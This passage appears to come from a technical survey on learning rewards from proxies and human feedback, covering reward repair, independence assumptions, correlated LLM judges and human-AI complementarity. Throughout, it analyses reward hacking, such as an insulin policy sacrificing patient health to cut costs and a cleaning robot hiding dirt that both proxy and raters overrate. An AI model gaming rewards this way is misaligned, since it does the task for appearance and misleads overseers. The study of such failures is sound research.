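The regret bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. It also applies only to a version of the method that can stop using the reference policy and instead compare the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding such a pair is intractable in the larger environments, so the main experiments left this option out, and the bound doesn't cover them. Under a different theorem that does cover them, a trained policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy. Both results assume that preferences come from the true reward, and only the regret bound allows random errors in them.

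The experiments used four environments known for reward hacking: the highway, the garden, the lockdown task and a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. The lockdown proxy ignores the political downsides of restrictions, so a policy trained on it keeps restrictions in place even when infections are low. The insulin proxy prioritizes keeping treatment costs low, so its policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

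In all four environments, the repaired proxy led to a policy that beat the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than every alternative except in the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later repeated the comparison with nine runs per method. In every environment except traffic, their method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. No alternative significantly beat it once it had begun to collect preferences.

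In further tests, fitting g with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, without the two penalties, made the results worse and less stable in all four environments. A reference policy with random initial weights worked about as well as the original one, because the method uses the reference policy as a contrast, not as a model to imitate. Replacing the proxy with a random neural network prevented the method from reaching near-optimal performance in the garden, so the method depends on the proxy containing some information about the task. In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually made the patient's outcomes worse.

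Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated preferences in all these experiments because collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much. They generated every preference from the true reward, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the garden, increasing the noise setting by 10% made no difference, but doubling it reduced performance. With the setting doubled, a pair that had 90% correct labels has only 75%. The better run remains the more likely choice at any noise setting. None of the experiments used preferences that lean towards the worse run, so the results show how well the method repairs a biased proxy with noisy but unbiased feedback.

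### What the repair loss does with a shared mistake

The following derivation from the loss function shows what would happen if the preferences were biased in the same direction as the proxy. It is not an experiment that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported.

Let A be the merging car and B the stopped car, and suppose the reference policy merges. The policy trained on average speed blocks the ramp, so the method compares these two behaviours in the first round. The proxy scores B 3 points higher than A. This time the raters see clips that show only the highway, and 88 of 100 choose B.

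The original proxy also ranks B first, so those 88 comparisons go into the agreement set, where L⁺ penalises any correction to either car. L⁺ is based on the assumption that if the proxy and the rater rank a pair the same way, the proxy's scores for that pair are correct. Here the proxy and the rater are both wrong. The 12 comparisons in which a rater chose A go into the disagreement set, where L⁻ penalises any correction to A. Both penalties therefore pull g towards zero, and B's lead stays close to 3.

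As more comparisons accumulate, the penalties weaken and the preference loss matters more. If D is B's lead under the repaired reward, the average preference loss is

−0.88 · log sigmoid(D) − 0.12 · log sigmoid(−D)

The preference loss is smallest at a lead of D = log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and the penalties are smallest at a lead of 3, so the fitted lead is between 2 and 3 for any positive λ₁ and λ₂. The stopped car still leads after the penalties have decayed. If 98 of the 100 raters had chosen B, the preference loss would be smallest at a lead of about 3.9, and the repair would increase the proxy's error.

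In the next round, the policy trained on the repaired reward still stops the car. The method always sorts pairs by the original proxy, so most of the new comparisons also join the agreement set. The policy then stays the same from one round to the next. The theorem guarantees that such a policy is at least as good as the reference policy, but only if the labels follow the true reward. These raters' labels don't, and the policy settles on behaviour that is worse than the reference policy's.

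Agreement can stop the repair early even when every label is correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a small environment in which one round of repair leads the policy to a better option than the reference policy's choice. The next preference label is consistent with this, and the loss discourages any further change to the reward. A still better option exists, but the method never compares it with anything. The resulting policy still improves on the reference policy, unlike the one in the highway example.

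Feedback from better-informed raters could still reverse the ranking. Suppose some raters see clips that include the ramp, and 88% of them choose the merging car. Their comparisons pull down the reward for waiting on the ramp. But the agreement set contains runs with the same behaviour, so L⁺ counteracts the correction, most strongly in the early rounds when λ₁ is largest. The preference loss also counts every rater equally. If the two groups are the same size, each car gets half of all choices, and the preference loss is smallest when the cars are tied. The preference loss favours merging only if the raters who can see the ramp outnumber those who can't.

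## Which independence assumptions are made, and what each guarantees

The repair loss treats agreement between the proxy and the rater as evidence that the proxy is right. Jiang and colleagues instead assume that the two sources go wrong in different places. Bayesian methods assume that the sources' reports are independent given the true reward. These similar-sounding assumptions guarantee different things, and most allow shared mistakes.

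The table lists five independence assumptions. As defined earlier, M_P and M_H are the sets of pairs that the proxy and the person rank wrongly, x_P and x_H are the reports the learner receives from them, and e_P and e_H are their errors.

| Assumption | Formal statement | Does it rule out shared mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint errors | M_P and M_H have no pair in common | Yes |
| Conditional independence | P(x_P and x_H, given r\*) = P(x_P, given r\*) · P(x_H, given r\*) | No |
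| Independent feature corruption | P(both sources have the wrong weight for a feature) = p_P · p_H, where p is each source's chance of a wrong weight | No |
| Uncorrelated errors | mean(e_P · e_H) = mean(e_P) · mean(e_H), taken over behaviours | No |
| One unbiased source | r_P = r\* + c or r_H = r\* + c, for some constant c | Yes |

### Disjoint errors

If the two sources never misrank the same pair, any ranking they agree on is correct. But the learner can't tell from this assumption which source to believe when they disagree. Suppose there are two pairs of behaviours. In the first, the proxy scores the worse behaviour 3 points higher, and the person scores the better one 2 points higher. In the second, the person is wrong by 3 points and the proxy is right by 2. A weighted sum ranks the first pair correctly only if the proxy's weight is below 0.4, and the second only if it is above 0.6.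 No single weight ranks both correctly, even though the sources share no mistake, so the learner would need to know where each source fails.

ICoPro's premise is about single steps, and errors in different steps can add up to a shared mistake about a whole run. Suppose run A is worth 10 and run B is worth 8. Run B passes through one state that only the proxy overrates and another that only the person overrates, each by 3 points. Both sources score B at 11 and A at 10, so every weighted sum of the two ranks B higher. Taking the lower of the two scores in each state would give B's true total of 8, but only because all the errors here are overestimates.

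Disjoint errors also overlap less than they would by chance. If each source misranks 20% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of pairs will be misranked by both. A designer therefore can't justify assuming disjoint errors by arguing that the sources work independently. There has to be some reason why each source is reliable wherever the other fails.

### Conditional independence

Jeon and colleagues multiply likelihoods, which gives the correct probabilities if the reports are conditionally independent and each likelihood is accurate, though the second requirement is easy to overlook.

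Return to the cleaning robot, and let the learner start with even odds on whether cleaning or hiding the dirt is better. It assumes that each source names the better behaviour 80% of the time. A report in favour of hiding is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if hiding really is better. Both sources favour hiding, so the learner calculates

odds = 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1

which is a probability of about 94%. Now let the person copy the proxy's verdict. Once the learner has the first report, the second was certain to match it and adds nothing, so only 4 to 1 is warranted, or 80%. Finally, let both sources favour hiding whatever the truth is, because both register only visible dirt. Each report is then equally likely either way, and the odds should stay even.

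Copying violates conditional independence, but the last case doesn't, because a report that never varies carries no information about any other report. The formula in the table therefore holds exactly, but the figure of 80% is wrong here. It may be right as an average, since a source can rank 80% of all pairs correctly and still favour hidden dirt every time.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) uses a stronger assumption that prevents this. Given the reward of an action, the feedback must not depend on the action itself or on the situation. Suppose each action is either a success or a failure, and a program that reads the feedback labels 80% of successes and 20% of failures as successes. If a policy succeeds a fraction V of the time, its measured success rate is

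0.8V + 0.2(1 − V) = 0.2 + 0.6V

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.74, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.50. The program makes many mistakes, but they affect every policy in the same way and don't change the ranking. If both sources met this condition with these error rates, they could not share a mistake about which policy is better. Hiding the dirt breaks the condition because it is a failure that gets the same feedback as a success.

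Two people who judge from the same photograph can violate ordinary conditional independence without speaking to each other, because if the photograph is misleading, both are likely to be wrong. Their judgements aren't independent given r\* alone, though they may be independent given both r\* and the photograph.

Jeon and colleagues describe another way for the independence assumption to fail. They consider it natural when the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, since the person then thinks about only one kind at a time. It fails when the person can choose, because someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting its path also reveals something about the corrections that were available. In a small simulated grid with lava, a robot that took this choice into account learned more than one that treated each signal separately. But it did badly when it assumed a careful choice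 and the simulated person had picked the kind of feedback at random. Assuming independence in the lava grid wasted information rather than counting it twice, as it does with copied reports.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies the independence assumption to several proxies written by one designer, each for a different training environment. The paper calls this "a reasonable simplifying assumption" because the designer bases each proxy only on the true reward and the environment at hand. In studies with 30 people on grid navigation and 60 on a simulated robot arm, writing separate proxies took about 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. The resulting behaviour also lost about 70% less true reward in new environments.

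Ratner and colleagues showed every participant the ideal path and asked only for a reward that would reproduce it, so no one could be mistaken about what good behaviour was. A designer who misunderstands the task, however, may make the same mistake in every environment. Treating five proxies as independent when each gives odds of 4 to 1 produces combined odds of 1,024 to 1, but if all five repeat one judgement, the odds should still be only 4 to 1.

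*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop, and trains a single reward model on all four. The researchers tested this method in small grid worlds by making the comparisons or demonstrations noisier than the model assumed, adding random errors to the ratings, or changing how readily the simulated person stopped the agent. In the two grids they report in most detail, the agent trained on all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance when they corrupted only the comparisons, ratings or stops. An agent trained only on one corrupted kind kept as little as 10%. Corrupting the demonstrations reduced the combined agent to between 38% and 50% of its performance, and corrupting all four kinds reduced it to between 43% and 50%.

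The other kinds of feedback can therefore make up for most failures in any one of them. However, none of these corruptions made different kinds of feedback favour the same wrong behaviour. Baur and colleagues generated all the feedback by simulation and left systematic human biases to future work.

### Uncorrelated errors

Two sources can have unrelated noise and the same bias. Write each report as the true reward plus a bias and a noise term:

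x_P = r\* + b_P + noise_P

x_H = r\* + b_H + noise_H

Averaging reduces independent noise, but the average bias stays at (b_P + b_H)/2. In the photograph example, the score for hiding stays 7.5 points too high.

Whether these reports are conditionally independent given r\* depends on what the learner knows about their biases. If it knows both biases, it can include them in the likelihoods, and neither report then helps predict the other once r\* is fixed. If the sources share a bias of unknown size, a high proxy score is a reason to expect a high human score even with r\* fixed. Multiplying the likelihoods then counts the shared bias as two separate pieces of evidence.

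The assumption of uncorrelated errors usually covers bias too, and compares the total errors of the two sources across many behaviours. If the errors also average zero and are equally large, the mean squared error of the average is half that of either source. That guarantee says nothing about which behaviour comes out on top:

| | True reward | Proxy | Person | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
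| Behaviour A | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Behaviour B | 6 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Behaviour C | 6 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Behaviour D | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every error here is 5 points up or down, and the two sources' errors are uncorrelated. Averaging the sources reduces the mean squared error from 25 to 12.5. But an agent that follows the average picks A, which has a true reward of 2, while an agent that follows either source alone picks B or C and gets 6. Both sources also make the same mistake of ranking A above D. Uncorrelated errors still sometimes fall in the same direction, and training selects for behaviours that both sources overrate.

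### Inverse reward design

Using Bayes' rule on a proxy requires a likelihood for it, that is, a model of how a designer with a given aim comes to write a given formula. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, supplied one. A designer tests a proxy in certain training environments and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The proxy is therefore evidence about what counts as good behaviour in those environments, and not a definition of what is good everywhere:

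P(proxy | r\*) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward, in training, of the behaviour that the proxy produces)

The number β measures how well the designer chooses proxies. Calculating the probability that the designer would choose a given proxy requires solving a planning problem for every proxy they could have written, which is rarely feasible. In one approximation, the robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

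In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only where there is no lava, so her proxy reward gives lava no penalty. Rewards that differ only in their weight on lava produce the same behaviour in her tests. Her proxy is therefore equally likely under all of them, and the robot stays uncertain about lava. It samples rewards from its posterior and plans a route that does well even if the least favourable sample applies at each step. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally.

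The method protects the robot in situations the designer never tested, but it can make matters worse if the designer tested a situation and misjudged the result. Suppose crossing lava loses 5 points if lava is harmful, the detour around it loses 1 point, and β is 1. The designer can write a proxy that ignores lava or one that avoids it. Under the model, the probability that the designer ignores lava is about 0.018 if it is harmful and about 0.73 if it is harmless. A designer who tests the robot on lava but overlooks the damage gives the robot evidence that favors lava being harmless by about 41 to 1. A rater who overlooks the same damage would raise those odds further.

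A variation with two sensors has the same limit. During training, both sensors identify the terrain correctly. At test time, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The robot can't tell which sensor the true reward depends on, so it heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target. If lava looked like the target to both, every reward in the posterior would score it as the target, and the robot would drive into the lava.

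Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model implicitly assumes that errors are independent and follow one fixed distribution. They leave systematic designer biases to future work. They also point out that a robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Independent feature corruption and Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues extended the idea to two reward functions that may conflict, each a weighted sum of features. In one kind of error they consider, each weight in each reward has some chance of being wrong, independently of the other reward. If that chance is 10%, both rewards have the wrong weight for a given feature 1% of the time. If two wrong weights are never equal, then when the weights differ, at least one is right about 95% of the time. Across 50 features, however, there is about a 40% chance that at least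 one feature has the wrong weight in both rewards.

The assumption fails when both sources overlook a feature for the same reason. The average-speed proxy gives no weight to cars waiting on the ramp, and neither do raters whose clips show only the highway. Both weights are zero, so there is no disagreement to signal that the weight may be wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted an alternative to multiplying likelihoods because Bayes' rule can produce nonsense when two confident sources conflict. For example, suppose the first source's report has probability 0.001 under reward X and 0.9 under reward Y, while the second's has probability 0.9 under X and 0.002 under Y. Under a third reward, Z, each report has probability 0.05. The products are 0.0009 for X, 0.0018 for Y and 0.0025 for Z, so Z is the most probable reward even though it fits neither report well. The result depends on very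 small probabilities that nobody has measured accurately.

They propose retreating to a broader distribution over rewards, and list four desiderata for it:

- The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. This protects against independent corruption.
- It should include compromises between features. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, the options between a nine-hour flight for $1 and a one-hour flight for $9 should stay open.
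- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strongest version, this applies separately to each feature of the behaviour.
- The behaviours that the two sources lead to should appear about equally often.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces each reward in the distribution in three steps:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
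2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run pursues the first source's reward with probability b and the second's otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Because the runs come only from the two input rewards, every reward in the distribution leads to some mixture of their behaviours. MIRD therefore satisfies the balance requirement and the strong version of the agreement requirement, but neither of the first two requirements. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates runs for rewards that combine weights from both sources. It satisfies the first two requirements and the balance requirement, but only a weak form of the agreement requirement, which applies only when every such combination leads to the same behaviour.

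The experiments with these methods used a simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. No step is reversible. The agent avoids actions that would make it much worse at satisfying other rewards in its distribution. When one source rewarded only cake and the other only toast, the best response was to make dough and stop. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let a large weight on toast override a small one on cake, though they sometimes did nothing. Adding the two rewards always led to toast.

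In another test, one source gave cake a weight of 3 and the other gave toast a weight of 3, while both gave pasta a weight of 1. Neither source on its own would lead to pasta, so MIRD made the flour into dough, which ruled pasta out. MIRD-IF kept the flour because both weights of 3 might be wrong, in which case pasta would be best. Keeping the flour is right if the sources can independently overrate the dishes they weight most, but it only causes delay if at least one source leads to the right dish.

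In the test described earlier, one method failed to bake another cake even though both sources favoured it. That method applied Bayes' rule and treated each source's weights as the true weights plus wide Gaussian noise. It gave cakes about a 22% chance of being bad, and its uncertainty would have been the same if the sources had conflicted. MIRD's uncertainty grows when the sources conflict and shrinks when they agree. If both sources lead the cleaning robot to hide the dirt, the robot hides it in every simulated run, whatever the value of b, and all the inferred rewards lead to hiding.

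The more a method relies on its inputs to show what is desirable, the less it can protect against errors in them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their agreement requirement.

### One unbiased source

If one source is unbiased, it ranks every pair correctly once there is enough data to average out its noise, so the sources share no mistakes. The simulated preferences used to test reward repair were unbiased by design. But the learner also needs information about which source is unbiased. Without it, either ranking could be correct when the sources disagree. Even a correct source can be outweighed, as happens to the person who inspects the room when the proxy's weight exceeds 0.8.

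A source can be biased and still rank behaviours correctly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied people's ratings in problems where an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. If a bias can be any number added to the true reward, it can reverse the order of two actions, and then no amount of data identifies the better one. They therefore assume that the average rating always rises with the true reward. They argue that a real annotator's bias shouldn't prevent the annotator from recognising the best action on average, but in the hidden-dirt example it does.

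Even a bias that preserves the order of the rewards slows learning. In Ji and colleagues' main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, as when people with strong opinions mark poor work down too harshly. True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03. With the same noise, the learner needs about 11 times as many ratings to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues proved that in the hardest problems of this kind, halving the lost reward takes 16 times as many ratings. Under their bound for unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, it takes only about four times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

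They also proved that it isn't always enough for the average ratings to put actions in the correct order. A standard cautious algorithm marks down actions with few ratings by an amount based on the variance of the noise. If extreme ratings are more common than that variance suggests, a bad action with a few lucky ratings can still look best. In the worst case, the algorithm keeps losing a fixed amount of reward even with a very large dataset.

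These results seem to favour comparisons over ratings, but the analysis gave the bias only to the ratings. Ji and colleagues therefore put the same bias into the comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(h(r\*(A)) − h(r\*(B)))

Here h is the function that turns a true reward into an average rating, such as the square in their example. For a single choice between two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, they proved that

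(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25 · σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings are more efficient whenever σ² is 4 or less, and if it is 1, the learner needs less than a quarter as many. The advantage of comparisons in this theory therefore depends on their being less biased or less noisy than ratings. Ji and colleagues think they probably are, because methods based on comparisons have done well in practice, but they didn't measure either kind of bias.

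Under the biased model, asking the same people in a different format also may not remove the bias. Ratings and comparisons would both eventually rank every pair correctly if h preserved the order. But if these people score a room with hidden dirt above a clean one, both formats will have the same bias.

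## How much a second source is worth when errors overlap

Even if two sources have the same bias, the second can still reduce noise, though it helps less if their noise is correlated. Suppose each of n sources reports the true reward plus a common bias b and a noise term:

x_i = r\* + b + noise_i

Every noise term averages zero and has variance s², and any two of them have correlation c. Averaging the reports leaves the bias at b. The variance of the average noise is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of c · s², divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives

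mean squared error = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The table shows the error when b and s are both 1.

| Number of sources | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 0.4 | Effective number of sources if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

With uncorrelated noise, a second source reduces the error from 2 to 1.5, but adding more sources can't bring it below 1, the squared bias. If the noise has a correlation of 0.4 between sources, the limit is 1.4.

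The last column uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The effective number of sources is how many sources with uncorrelated noise would give an equally noisy average. If c, the correlation between any two sources' noise, is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/c, however many sources there are.

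This formula doesn't include the bias b, so the effective number measures redundancy but not a bias common to all the sources. Suppose raters who see only photographs overrate hidden dirt by 7 points, and their scores also contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. A hundred such raters count as a hundred effective sources, but averaging their scores reduces the mean squared error only from 58 for a single rater to 49.09, of which 49 comes from the shared bias.

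In practice, researchers estimate c from many items with known answers. The bias term is the average error over the items, and errors that vary from item to item count as noise. Two sources that make the same mistake on some items but not others have a higher c. The effective number reflects that overlap but doesn't show which items are affected. If the answer key contains the same mistake, the mistake counts as a correct answer.

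### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this redundancy in a panel of nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

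The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates as the real judges on easy, medium and hard items, but with independent errors. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

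All nine real judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Unanimous answers from independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Agreement still carried some information, because accuracy was only 63.1% when at least one judge dissented.

Better methods of combining the judges' votes barely helped. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without using the correct answers, scored 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. No weighted vote could have corrected the 51 sentence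 pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

Some correlation is unavoidable because hard items cause more errors for everyone. Kohli estimated the effective number of independent labels for people by drawing ten labels per item from the recorded human answers. The draws for each item were independent, but the effective number was only 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. For the models, however, sorting the sentence pairs into ten difficulty levels explained only 13.5% of the gap.

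Accuracy can be high even when the effective number of votes is low. On a dataset of paired AI answers, the same panel had only 1.99 effective votes but was right 92.7% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from a panel of 21 judge configurations used to check labels for e-commerce data. That panel did better than every individual judge.

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a panel of 32 models on the three collections of language tasks Kohli had used, and found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the panel's votes on each item with those of 100 people and split the squared error into two parts, much as in the formula above. The squared average error made up 0.1% to 11.3% of the total, so most of the panel's error varied from item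 to item.

Choosing less redundant judges helped a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, which tends to overstate such gains.

These panels contained only language models, so the correlations don't show how much the errors in a proxy reward and human feedback overlap. If those errors also had a correlation of 0.391, the two together would be worth 1.44 independent sources.

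### When a second source makes a decision worse

A redundant source can do harm if the person using it doesn't allow for the overlap. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled its effect on a person who estimates an unknown quantity with help from an AI system. They measure the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The model has four quantities:

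- τ₀ is the precision of the person's prior knowledge, before any evidence about the case.
- τ_H is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

A person who neglects the overlap weights the prior, their own evidence and the AI's report by their precisions. The expected squared error is then

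loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss if the AI's evidence were entirely new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Suppose the prior has precision 1 and the person has four clues, each also with precision 1. Without the AI, the person gives the prior and each clue equal weight, and the loss is 1/5, or 0.200. Now the AI reports one clue that the person already has. The person counts it twice, so it gets a weight of 2/6, while the prior and the other three clues get 1/6 each. The loss is the sum of the squared weights, (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/36, or 0.222, which matches the formula's 1/6 + 2/36. If the AI's clue had been new, the loss would have fallen to 0.167.

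In this model, an AI report always helps if the overlap λ is below one half. Above that, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), which is 2.5 for the prior and clues above and an overlap of 0.75. A person who knew the overlap and allowed for it would never do worse with the AI's report than without it.

The learner in the earlier cleaning-robot example made the same error when it counted a copied verdict as new evidence. Allowing for the overlap would correct the weights but would not remove a shared bias. Amin and colleagues leave such bias out of their model by assuming that every clue is right on average.

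*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust factor β, which scales the weight a person gives the AI. If the person ignores the overlap, a weak AI does harm only when λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This cutoff is again one half at full trust (β = 1) but rises to 0.75 at β = 0.5, so trusting the AI less can protect someone who counts evidence twice.

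Kong and colleagues found little sign of this harm in their data. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o or a small Llama model, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlaps between the workers and the two models were only 0.07 and 0.13. The workers gave the AI's advice slightly more than a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. With GPT-4o, the workers reached 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for the model alone, so much of the remaining loss came from underusing the advice.

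### When a pair can beat its better member

A person and an AI system are complementary if together they do better than either does alone. Several theorems state when this is possible, but their thresholds differ because they make different assumptions about the person and about how the pair combines its answers. For a person who neglects correlation, Amin and colleagues proved that complementarity requires

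λ < 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

For the person with four clues, the limit on overlap is 0.9. Even below that limit, combining the two sources helps only for some levels of AI precision. At an overlap of 0.75, the AI's precision must be between 2.5 and about 4.6. A less precise AI makes the person less accurate, while a more precise one does better without the person.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a careful person who doesn't know how good the AI is and wants to be certain of gaining from it. For numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, they proved that this is possible if and only if

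γ < δ · (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2 to guarantee that the pair does better than the person alone. For a better forecaster, with only 10% noise, γ must be below 0.05. Even then, the pair could do worse than the AI alone. The threshold no longer applies if the person knows how the two forecasts relate to the truth, because any new information then helps.

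Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between people's errors and those of language models. It was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions, where the cautious combination brought no measurable gain. On forecasts of survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the combination reduced the squared error by about 3%.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that once the error correlation reaches a certain threshold, no rule based on two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For equally accurate members near 50% accuracy, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy, a. The paper applies this approximation to members with 80% accuracy and concludes that they need a correlation below 0.8 to outperform the better member. But the approximation is meant for accuracies near 50%. For equally accurate members,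 the paper's fuller formula simplifies to a²/(1 − a), which gives a threshold of 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. The threshold at 80% can't be reached, because no correlation can exceed 1.

The impossibility claim also conflicts with the error formula at the start of this section. If two equally accurate members have jointly normal signals, averaging the signals reduces the noise variance from s² to s²(1 + c)/2 whenever c is below 1. In Guo and colleagues' model, the confidence scores reveal the signals, so a rule based on confidence can average them.

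A high error correlation makes the possible gain from a second source small. Two sources with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.9 disagree on only 3.2% of yes-or-no questions. If the more confident source is right in 60% of those disagreements, following it raises accuracy from 80% to 80.3%. Guo and colleagues' image-recognition data fit this conclusion. Pairs below their correlation threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3.

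Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that for each kind of case, the pair's loss lies between the person's loss and the algorithm's. The pair can then have a lower average loss than either member only if each member is better on some kinds of case. In one of their examples, with two equally common kinds, the person's loss is 1.15 on the first and 0.35 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. If the better member gets three quarters of the weight in each kind, the pair's average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the person and 0.5 for the algorithm. The assumption rules out any gain from averaging noise within one kind of case, so two equally good members could never do better together if every case were alike.

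*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a condition, with no correlation threshold, for a person and an AI to be more accurate together than either is alone. When the two disagree, decisions that follow the person must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that follow the AI. This condition is necessary and sufficient if the final decision always follows the two when they agree.

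They checked this against seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In a study of knee scans, when doctors disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The doctors' final accuracy across all cases was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, doctors were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched to the AI's. Their final accuracy across all cases was 80%, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI. In three of the seven studies, doctors who saw the AI's answer were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone.

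Combining two sources that meet any of these conditions can still leave their shared mistakes in place, because the theorems concern average performance. If two sources are each 80% accurate, they are both wrong on 4% of yes-or-no questions when their errors are uncorrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 18.4% when it is 0.9. Even a perfect method of settling their disagreements would therefore reach at most 96%, 88% or 81.6% accuracy, respectively.

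In the endoscopy study, the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 cases. The doctors still reached the right diagnosis in 245 of these. A rule that only settles disagreements between the doctor and the AI could not have corrected any of them. But in 173 other cases, the doctors abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given.

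## Why people and proxy rewards come to make the same mistakes

A proxy reward and human feedback often share a designer, evidence or training data, so an error from any of these can cause the same mistake in both. This makes shared mistakes more likely than they would be by chance. Raters may also rely on a model that makes the same errors as the proxy. Training can add further shared mistakes by finding behaviour that both sources overrate.

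### One designer behind both sources

A designer who overlooks something when writing a proxy may overlook it again when writing the raters' instructions. In Jiang and colleagues' driving task, the labellers' instructions described the same crash penalty as the proxy. Lang and colleagues note that raters' choices may also follow a written policy or specification of how a model should behave. This reduces noise by making raters more consistent, but they are all likely to miss whatever the document omits. If the designer also bases an automatic score on the document, that proxy has the same gap.

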